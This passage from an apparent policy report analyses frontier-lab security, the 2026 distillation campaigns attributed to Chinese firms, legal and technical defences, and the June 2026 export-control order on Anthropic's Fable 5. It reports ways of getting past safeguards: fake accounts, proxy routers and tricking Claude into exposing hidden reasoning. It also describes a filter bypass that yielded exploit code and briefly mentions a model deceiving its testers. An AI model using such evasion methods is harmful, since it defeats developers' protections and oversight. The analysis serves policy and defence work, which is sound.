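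The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Signatories to the Code of Practice must state which attackers their defences should stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups. They must also report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days.

A stronger law could base the required level of security on what a model can do, much as Google DeepMind's framework does, and have testers attempt a break-in. That would be practical for weights, because testers can tell whether they got the file out. Testing whether 500 researchers keep algorithmic secrets at conferences would be much harder. A regulator could check that a company compartmentalizes information, keeps access lists and holds exit interviews, but these measures show that the company is trying to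 protect its secrets more than that it is succeeding.

### What security does to the pace of research

Security slows the company that adopts it as well as the followers it keeps out. If researchers lose a fifth of their productive time to restrictions on sharing, software progress falls by about 12% under the weights in Tadepalli's model. If they lose half, it falls by about 32%. The 12% fall is close to the effect of a 90-day waiting period during which the previous model keeps working at 80% of the new one's speed. These figures are only examples, because nobody has measured how much research time an AI laboratory would lose at security levels 4 and 5, but a company in a close race has an obvious reason to stop at level 3.

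The restrictions may still be worth it to a developer that wants to slow down safely. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead of rivals who do their own research, but one of them can steal each new model a month after the leader finishes it. If the leader waits 90 days before letting the model do research, the thief will use it for two months before the leader does. If the leader can prevent the theft, it can wait 90 days and still be about five months ahead. Rules that delay the use of new models depend on security if rivals are willing to steal.

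Nothing makes the leader use the time that way, since neither RAND framework includes any duty to be careful.

### Secrecy inside the laboratory

The measures that stop spies also make an AI company harder to oversee. At level 4 of RAND's framework, a company monitors staff by combining records of building entry, travel and meetings with the content of their messages. It also reviews what they publish and plants slightly different false details in different copies of a document to trace leaks. An engineer who wants to warn a regulator about a dangerous experiment would face the same monitoring as a foreign agent. The framework requires whistleblower protection from level 2 upwards, but a company that can read its employees' messages can easily work out who complained.

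Compartments also reduce the number of people who understand how the whole system works. One team may know that a model deceives its testers, and another that the model now writes the training code, but neither team knows both facts. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Unless the rules made an exception, this would shut out an outside evaluator who needs to see how the parts fit together. A small oversight team with access to everything seems worth the risk, even though it would become the most valuable target for attackers.

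This arrangement also concentrates power in the few executives who can see across the compartments. At level 5, the state would gain power too, because only people cleared by one national government could access certain secrets. Officials could decide who does frontier research by granting or withdrawing clearances, and they might favour laboratories that do as they ask.

### How long a secret lasts

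A secret loses its value when a better method replaces it or when rivals discover it themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, but they don't try to measure how long these advantages last. The duration depends largely on what outsiders can see. A subtle change to the training process may leave no trace in the finished model, but a new ability is visible the day the product launches, and rivals then know that reproducing it will be worth the effort.

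Suppose a rival has 16 plausible approaches to a problem, only one of which works, and needs a month to test each. Testing them one at a time, the rival will take 8.5 months on average to find the right one. If the leader's product shows that only four of them could work, the average falls to 2.5 months. If AI agents then double the speed of testing, it falls to about five weeks. At that point, preventing theft preserves about five weeks of the leader's advantage, down from 8.5 months.

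Reasoning models are the best-known recent example. OpenAI previewed its first, o1, in September 2024 and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of similar strength, and described how it was trained. The secret lasted about four months after rivals learned that the result was possible. DeepSeek may have started before it saw o1, and a follower can learn something from another model's outputs, so the case doesn't show how fast a company can rediscover a method unaided.

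DeepSeek also published R1's method, which revealed the secret to everyone else. A secret is therefore likely to last less time when more rivals are capable of finding it. If a single follower has a 10% chance each month of finding a method, the secret has a 53% chance of lasting six months. With five such followers working independently, the chance falls to 4%. A follower that finds the method might keep it secret, as the leader did, but if it publishes the method to win users or embarrass a competitor, all the other followers get it too.

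Faster research shortens these lifetimes further. The secrets that will last longest are methods that leave no trace in the product, such as a way of choosing training data, and practical knowledge of what failed. A launch doesn't reveal that knowledge, but departing staff can take it to their next job. Even a rival that knows exactly how a model works still has to gather the data and pay for the training run, so keeping the weights secure for one generation gives the leader protection that keeping a method secret may not.

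## Legal and contractual limits on distillation

A lagging developer that cannot steal a model's weights can still distil the model by paying for its answers and training on them. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. Distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed, and existing American law is poorly suited to dealing with it.

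### How a student model learns from a teacher

The copier collects questions that require the ability it wants, such as fixing a broken program. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and stores the answers along with any reasoning the teacher shows. It may discard answers that fail a check, such as programs that don't run. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce the same text when given the same questions.

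In the classic form, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student also sees the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word. Training minimises

L = (1 − w) × H(y, p) + w × τ² × KL(q_τ ‖ p_τ)

where p stands for the student's probabilities and q for the teacher's. H(y, p) is the ordinary penalty for giving the correct answer y a low probability. KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they match. The "temperature" τ flattens both sets of probabilities so that unlikely words count for more, τ² makes up for the weaker training signal that results, and w sets the balance between the two terms.

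A commercial developer doesn't hand over q. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes the usual situation, in which the copier sees only text. The student then minimises

L = −Σ log p(y_t | question, earlier words)

where y_t is the word the teacher wrote at position t. Text is enough because the teacher picks each word according to its own probabilities. Averaged over many answers, this loss equals KL(q ‖ p) plus a constant that the student can't change, so it pushes the student towards the same target with more noise. If the teacher chooses a certain word 70% of the time in some context, 1,000 samples would show this to within about three percentage points. More queries make up for the missing probabilities.

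Each query provides more training data when the model's reasoning is visible. The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, but a 2,000-word solution gives the student model 2,000 words to learn to predict.

Reasoning, coding and the use of software tools seem to transfer well to distilled models. Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that in the company's own experiments, distilled models became better at dangerous biological and cyber tasks even when the copied answers contained little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards do not transfer. Obscure facts probably transfer badly, since the distilled model can learn only those that the answers mention.

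### What a few thousand samples can teach

*Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) measured how much a student model gains from a small set of examples. The examples came from asking Qwen3-14B, an open model, 10,000 questions and keeping only the reasoning that led to a correct answer. Training on them raised the student's score from 71.0 to 75.8 on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 15.8 to 19.0 on a programming test. On two editions of AIME, a harder mathematics contest, its score rose from 8.9 to 14.4 and from 2.2 to 13.3. Each edition has only 30 problems, so the student solved about two more problems on the first and three more on the second.

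Distillation works best as a first step before reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers to questions with checkable solutions, and training favours the correct ones. In almost every case, reinforcement learning alone gave better first-attempt accuracy than distillation alone. But distillation did more to increase the number of problems a model could solve within many attempts, which gave later reinforcement learning more correct answers to build on. Models that received both kinds of training did best, but they had at most three billion parameters, so the size of the benefit may differ for frontier models.

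A copier therefore still needs chips for the second step, but it starts that step with a better model.

### The extraction reports of 2026

OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on competition with China on 12 February 2026. The News quotes OpenAI's claim that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, including "obfuscated third-party routers", and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect model outputs for distillation. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories.

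On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. On 10 June, the company told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made 28.8 million more through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The September report gave much higher totals, which the table combines with the February figure for MiniMax.

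| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in Anthropic's count | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 on the busiest day |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Up to February | No separate figure |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | No separate figure |
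| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |

In July, DeepSeek's traffic averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, nearly six times the total that Anthropic's February report had attributed to it. A seventh company, SenseTime, trained on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. MiniMax set up a resale service through a shell company, apparently to collect users' conversations.

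Mahmood told the House committee in April that Google and xAI had made similar complaints about Chinese companies. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies named StepFun and five of the companies in the table, called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

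### Replies and doubts

Alibaba, DeepSeek and DeepSeek's parent High-Flyer did not immediately answer Reuters' requests for comment on the accusations. Javaheri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's researchers rebutted claims about their R1 model in 2025, before the claims resurfaced. Beijing threatened "countermeasures" if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

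The counts don't show how much the copiers gained, because many of the exchanges were not training examples. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges. Over one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

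Some of the advisory's claims also fit poorly with the models' release dates. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and neither American model was available until after mid-2025. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of its models, but then the advisory's period is wrong. The advisory also says Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026, and Anthropic disabled it within days after a government order. K3 was public by early August, when *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) discussed its release. Data from Fable 5 could have helped in the last stages of K3's training but is very unlikely to have helped in the first.

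Anthropic argues that distillation makes chip controls look less effective than they are, because people credit Chinese engineers with progress that came from American models. The company supports those controls and sells Claude, so it has two reasons to favour this account. Only the accused companies could settle how much distillation helped, by training the same model with and without Claude's answers. Until one of them does, it is reasonable to believe that distillation saved them months of work on reasoning and coding, but the agencies' stronger claim that it is the core of the companies' progress remains unproven.

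Followers also benefit from leading models in ways other than distillation. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to build its training infrastructure and research model designs. A rule against training on outputs would not cover a company that only used Claude as a research assistant, although Anthropic's ban on access from China would.

### Terms of service and copyright

Anthropic's terms of service prohibit this kind of distillation. To win damages for breach of contract, Anthropic would have to show that the defendant accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss. But the defendant may never have opened an account. If a proxy service signed up under a false name, the proxy made the agreement, and Anthropic would have to prove that the laboratory was behind it or knowingly induced the breach. SenseTime made no promise to Anthropic when it bought conversations from a vendor.

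The loss is also hard to quantify. A copier that used valid payment cards paid for each answer, and the real damage is a stronger competitor, whose strength has many causes.

Copyright would reach further than a contract because it binds people who never signed anything, but it applies only if someone owns the text. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that American copyright requires a human author, which most raw model output lacks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also give their customers whatever rights exist in the answers. A student model doesn't copy the teacher model's code or weights, so the teacher's developer would struggle to identify a protected work that was copied.

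This weakness can also undermine the contract claim. Federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that would let a company restrict copying when copyright would not. In 2024 a federal judge in California used that reasoning to dismiss claims by the social network X against a company that scraped its public pages. A developer is in a better position than X was, because it could argue that its customers agreed to specific limits on a paid service, but the outcome is uncertain.

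### Trade secrets and computer misuse

Answers sold to millions of customers are hard to call trade secrets. Hidden reasoning is a much better candidate, because Anthropic encrypts it and the copiers had to trick Claude into revealing it. A trade-secret claim also requires improper means, and this deception could count.

A large collection of answers might also qualify as a trade secret, as an insurance case suggests. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that using a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. By analogy, a developer could argue that 151 million exchanges reveal something that one conversation does not.

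It is harder to prove that a competitor used a model's outputs than to prove that it had access to the model. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, notes that it is difficult to link particular outputs to a competitor's abilities. Anthropic's evidence is mostly about access. The company traced accounts through network addresses, shared payment methods and request data that matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. Such records can help identify who queried the model, but they can't establish how the outputs were used.

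Watermarking could help developers detect distillation. A developer can make its model favour certain words in a secret pattern that readers don't notice, and Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model trained on such text can pick up a detectable trace of the pattern. Rewriting the answers or mixing in other data weakens the trace.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access without authorisation, regardless of what the copier learned. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that people who are allowed into a system don't break this law just by using what they find there for a forbidden purpose, so breaking the terms of service is probably not enough. Using stolen account keys is a much clearer violation. Opening new accounts after a ban probably is too, because the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled in 2016 that a company broke the law by continuing to use Facebook after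 Facebook had revoked its permission.

Both laws are hard to enforce against defendants abroad. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and Chinese courts seldom enforce American judgments. American courts still have considerable power over a foreign company that does business in the United States. In 2024 an appeals court let Motorola recover profits that Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, had earned worldwide from stolen trade secrets, because Hytera had promoted the products at American trade shows. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, is more exposed to such a ruling than a start-up with no American assets.

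### Sanctions and pending bills

The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List without going to court if officials have reasonable cause to believe that the company's conduct harms American security or foreign policy. Suppliers then need a licence to sell it American goods. But Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported on 15 October that the department had listed no company over distillation. In June the department had held off listing DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, although an interagency committee considered the company a security risk.

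A listing would hurt a company mainly by cutting off hardware, and many Chinese laboratories already can't buy the best American chips. It would not stop the company from using fake accounts. The 2022 law that the government used against Linwei Ding's company, Zhisuan, in October 2026 can block a company's American property, but only if officials find significant theft of trade secrets, so it raises the same doubt about whether a model's answers are secret.

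| Tool | What someone must show | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Agreement, breach and loss | Account holders with assets in the court's reach |
| Copyright | Ownership of a protected work | Very few, since raw outputs usually have no owner |
| Trade secrets | Secrecy, improper means and use | Companies with some American business |
| Computer misuse | Access without permission | Account operators and proxy services |
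| Entity List | Reasonable cause to see a threat to security or foreign policy | Foreign companies that need American goods |

Congress has considered stronger measures. H.R. 8283 would use export controls and sanctions to raise the cost of distillation for foreign companies. Hansen (2026) calls it the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Huxiu reported on 10 July that the House had passed the bill, but on 15 November Hansen was still urging the federal government to pass it. It will lapse at the end of this Congress if it has not become law. On 22 October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) described a more modest proposal for NIST, the federal standards agency, to write guidance for companies.

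The executive branch has mainly issued warnings. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China and others of industrial-scale distillation. According to ASIS International, he was concerned that copiers could release products that match American models on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. Such a memo can direct officials' attention, but it does not penalise foreign companies.

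All of these legal and contractual tools work more slowly than the companies that copy models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

### What technical defences add

Developers have therefore relied on their own controls. Anthropic bans networks of linked accounts, asks suspicious users to prove their identity, and shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company now also rejects a request if someone has altered the conversation before the encrypted reasoning, because copiers had used such edits to expose that reasoning. This check applies to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, and to all accounts on Anthropic's newest models.

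Early evidence suggests that the new methods reduce the amount of data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as measuring the reduction in reasoning tokens (words or parts of words), so the figure is weaker evidence about ordinary answers. Even a 99% reduction would have left Alibaba with the reasoning from about 1.5 million exchanges over three months, or 150 times the number of questions in the *Hidden Thoughts* experiment.

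Hiding a model's reasoning also protects less than it appears to. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, a student model trained on reasoning that another model had reconstructed from summaries improved about as much after reinforcement learning as one trained on the full originals. *The Distillation Game* (2026) explains that a student can also learn from answers, corrections and records of tool use. A developer can't remove those without making the product worse for everyone.

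Rate limits face a similar problem, because a campaign can spread its requests across more accounts. On its busiest day, Alibaba's campaign averaged about 850 exchanges per account. Under a daily cap of 100 per account, it would have needed about 30,000 accounts to match that volume, and Anthropic has seen one proxy network run more than 20,000 at once. The cap would have made the campaign more expensive but probably not ended it.

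The security agencies advise developers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect copying. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) tested this defence with only some queries receiving altered answers. Student models performed about as well when up to half of their training answers were altered as when none were, and got much worse only at three-quarters or more. Javaheri and colleagues found that later reinforcement learning repaired most of the damage that a milder form of the defence did to student models. That form also made the teacher model 10% to 30% less accurate.

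Keeping a model private prevents distillation better than legal or contractual limits do. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which it had released to the general public. This gives a leading developer another reason to reserve its best models for internal use.

### The cost to researchers and small firms

Universities and small companies use distillation to make models they can afford to run, and to a provider their requests can look like those from fraudulent accounts used to copy its model. Suppose a detector catches 90% of 5,000 fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of a million honest ones. Of the 14,500 accounts it flags, 10,000 belong to honest users. A provider can reduce these errors by waiting for more evidence, but whoever is copying the model keeps collecting its outputs in the meantime.

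In June 2026, researchers protested over a hidden guardrail in Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic had described deep in a 319-page safety document (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic apologised within days. It promised to make the safeguard visible, so that suspected distillation requests would openly go to an older model (WinBuzzer, 2026). Silent changes are especially harmful in research, where a scientist may publish a result without knowing that the model's answer was deliberately weakened. However, making the safeguard visible also lets anyone trying to copy the model see which of their requests were detected.

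Other burdens are smaller but affect more people. Since February, Anthropic has checked applicants for its education, security-research and start-up programmes more strictly, because copiers had used these programmes to open accounts. Developers whose software edits earlier parts of a conversation have had to rewrite the software or let Claude continue without its previous reasoning, which can make the work much more expensive. A large company can afford this more easily than a two-person firm.

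### The developers' own training data

Critics see hypocrisy in these complaints, since the same companies trained their models on books, articles and code without the authors' permission. Developers have defended this in court as fair use, arguing that a model learns from the text and does not replace it. That defense makes it awkward for them to call it theft when others train a model on a chatbot's answers, which no one owns.

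The two cases differ in how the copier gets the material. It is wrong to use fake identities or stolen cards, or to evade bans, however valuable the answers are. But the same distinction counts against Anthropic. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims.

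A consistent law would punish deceptive access to a model but not learning from its outputs. That would also protect researchers and small firms that distil models they are entitled to use. It would not cover a laboratory that buys transcripts from a vendor, unless the law held buyers responsible when they had good reason to know how the vendor obtained the transcripts.

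## Export-control orders over access to a model

A company can distil a rival's model only while it can query that model. In June 2026 the US government used a single letter to bar all foreign nationals from accessing two of Anthropic's models. The government relied on export law, which officials had mostly applied to goods, software and technical documents.

### How export law can apply to a model

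The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a licence. Its rules cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers a model's weights to fit these rules most clearly, because the weights are the technology itself. A developer that sends the weights from San Francisco to its London office has exported something in the ordinary sense.

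Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is called a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If an Indian engineer on a work visa opens controlled model weights in San Francisco, the law treats her employer as having exported them to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under this rule.

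BIS usually sets licence requirements in published regulations, but it can also impose them on one company through a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

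The rules exclude published software and technology, meaning anything that anyone may obtain and pass on. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that this exclusion gave Anthropic a plausible defence, because its model was so widely available. The defence looks stronger for weights that anyone can download than for a model like Fable 5, whose users received answers but not the weights.

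### The rule that would have controlled some weights

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Besides restricting chips, the rule required licences to export the unpublished weights of certain models. The threshold was more than 10^26 training operations, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). A companion provision extended the control to some weights produced abroad.

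Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Pillsbury notes that the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, although some accounts describe it as dead from that day. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS formally removed most of it, including the entry for weights, on 19 November 2026. The government therefore never enforced a general control on weights, and in June 2026 it sought to restrict a particular model by letter.

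### The order of 12 June 2026

On 2 June, the administration issued an executive order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the order explicitly avoided a licensing regime. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 went to the general public with filters against dangerous uses such as hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

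Amazon researchers then found a way to get past Fable 5's filters. They prompted the model to find several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. An administration official told Axios that the government had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the company had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

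At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply.

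Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer within hours. The company's trouble with fraudulent accounts makes this explanation plausible, since a filter based on what users said about themselves would have let many foreign users through. According to Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, this was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

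Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company said other public models could find the same minor flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

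Anthropic's case was strengthened by its later tests, in which every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic also says that CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Sacks had described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". The government has not published evidence for that description, so outsiders have to rely mainly on the account of Anthropic, which wanted access to its product restored.

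### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

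Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and public access returned the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to find and repair security weaknesses, tell the government about malicious activity, and contribute to standards for later models.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives more detail on the company's side of the bargain. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to share information quickly about serious bypasses, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. The company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of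 cases but wrongly flags more ordinary coding requests. None of these terms concerns using the models to build their successors.

### The disputed legal authority

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence users. That regulation concerns a short list of countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country, including Canada and Britain.

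Both grounds also require an export, and answering a question sent from abroad is probably not one. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules if the provider handed over no source code or technology. In 2016 it added that having potential access to technology is not by itself a release.

Commerce could reply that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to a release. Harvard Law Review counters with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not the object code that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code. If that possibility doesn't make object code a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat one. Distillation is a more practical threat than the comparison implies, as Alibaba's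 151 million exchanges with Claude suggest. But a student model is still not a copy of the teacher's weights, so Harvard Law Review's objection mostly holds.

Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible" and distinguishes three things Commerce might be trying to control, which differ greatly in whom they affect.

| What Commerce controls | Legal footing | Who would lose access |
|---|---|---|
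| The weights | Strongest, since the file is itself technology | Overseas offices and foreign staff who handle the file |
| Dangerous answers | Arguable, if an answer helps someone develop a controlled item | Foreign users who ask for such answers |
| Any use of the model | Weakest, given BIS's past opinions | All foreign users and staff |

The June letter took the last approach. If it had controlled dangerous answers instead, the remedy would have been a better filter, which is what ended the dispute anyway.

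In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access. The Senate version, US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), would not have supported the June order. It covers only access to items on the Commerce Control List from outside the United States, through rented computing infrastructure, by people and companies connected to a few named countries. It leaves out foreign staff working in America. The bill will lapse at the end of this Congress unless it passes.

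BIS found an easier way to restrict remote access to chips. Its November rule requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The condition applies to the shipment of a physical object, and nothing is shipped when a customer queries a model in California.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to strike down the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The case was still pending when Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never decide whether access to a model is an export.

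### Licensing without rules

Ten days after choosing a voluntary scheme, the government was requiring one company to get permission to offer its product. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Lutnick later wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as an official would describe granting a licence. But the government had not published a test for the company to pass or set a deadline for a decision. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts such decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review.

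Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in statute, and it complained that no such process existed. Suspicion of favouritism was hard to avoid, because the Pentagon had already blacklisted the company after a dispute over military uses, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

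The best defence of the export-control order is that officials had few alternatives. The executive order gave them no power over a company that declined a request, and publishing the details of a working bypass would have helped attackers. Those reasons justify acting quickly and keeping some evidence confidential on the first day, but they don't explain why Commerce never published the standard that Anthropic eventually met.

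On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a short list of partners at the government's request, though it had received no such letter. OpenAI may have agreed for its own reasons, but a request is harder for any developer to refuse after Commerce has shown what it can do to a company that says no. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the country still lacks both a trusted process for judging these risks and proportionate remedies.

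### What the order did to research

The letter restricted who could use the models inside a laboratory, which no American law on frontier AI yet does, and it took effect the day it arrived. But it barred people by nationality, whatever work they were doing. American staff could still use both models to build the next one, and could set research agents to work on it.

By a rough calculation, barring foreign staff from a model slows research only slightly. Suppose 30% of a laboratory's researchers are foreign nationals, and each gets 80% as much done with the previous model as with the new one. Research labour falls by 6%, and under the weights in Tadepalli's model, software progress slows by about 3%. Anthropic's foreign staff lost Mythos 5 for 14 days, which on these assumptions would have set software progress back by about half a day. The order could do more harm to safety work if the excluded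 staff were the ones who knew how to repair the filters, as Rozenshtein warned at the time.

The effect on followers was also limited. While the order was in force, foreign companies could not distil Fable 5, but Anthropic's other models stayed on sale. Anthropic's count of Alibaba's exchanges with Claude covers May to July, which includes the whole shutdown.

### What an order limited to AI research would need

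A letter from Commerce might require a licence before anyone used a named model to develop other AI models. Commerce would first need a controlled item, and the model's weights could probably serve as one. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical criteria for models of concern under 0Y521, a holding category in its list of controls. Other developers would then know in advance which models the government considered dangerous.

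The order also requires an export, which is harder to establish. An American engineer in San Francisco who tells 1,000 agents to rewrite training code has sent nothing abroad, and the agents have no nationality. The June letter also covered "in-country" transfers, but in export law this means a change of user or use within a foreign country. A research order could therefore apply to overseas offices, foreign staff and perhaps foreign customers. A laboratory could comply by having an American colleague start the same jobs.

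Commerce would also need a better justification than the risk of foreign military use, since faster research at an American company doesn't by itself give a foreign army access to a model. The interim power over emerging technologies fits better, but it is also a power over exports. To restrict research by Americans, the government would need a domestic law, such as those proposed in the bills on approval and waiting periods. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) make a similar argument about AI policy in general, that the United States can't use export controls to stop frontier AI from spreading but can regulate it better at home.

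### Weights that people have already downloaded

The June order worked because both models ran on servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights as a two-terabyte file, anyone with a one-gigabit connection could have downloaded them in about four and a half hours. Lutnick's letter arrived three days after launch, and by then taking the file off Anthropic's website would not have deleted the copies people had already downloaded.

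Export rules generally don't cover weights that a developer has published for anyone to download and share, because the rules exclude published information. The January 2025 rule covered only closed weights. An order also can't withdraw a model that a foreign company makes and runs abroad. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced the Amazon results in Anthropic's tests.

Heavy use of these orders could make downloadable models more popular. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls push buyers towards other countries' products, even inferior ones. A foreign firm that lost Fable 5 overnight has a good reason to prefer a weaker model on its own servers, where a US order could not cut off its access. Commerce could try to order a developer not to publish its weights in the first place, but such an order would face constitutional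 limits on controlling publication.

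## Controls on the hiring and movement of researchers

The people who built a model still know how to build another after a government cuts off access to it. A rival can gain some of that knowledge by hiring one of them, without obtaining the weights or stealing documents. Employers and governments therefore try to control where researchers work, through contracts, lawsuits, background checks, visas and, in China, limits on leaving the country.

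### How know-how moves with people

A written training recipe describes what worked, but it usually leaves out what the team tried first and how its members could tell that a run was going wrong. In the earlier example, where a rival has 16 approaches to test, hiring someone who knows which one works cuts the average search from 8.5 months to one month, even if the new hire brings no files.

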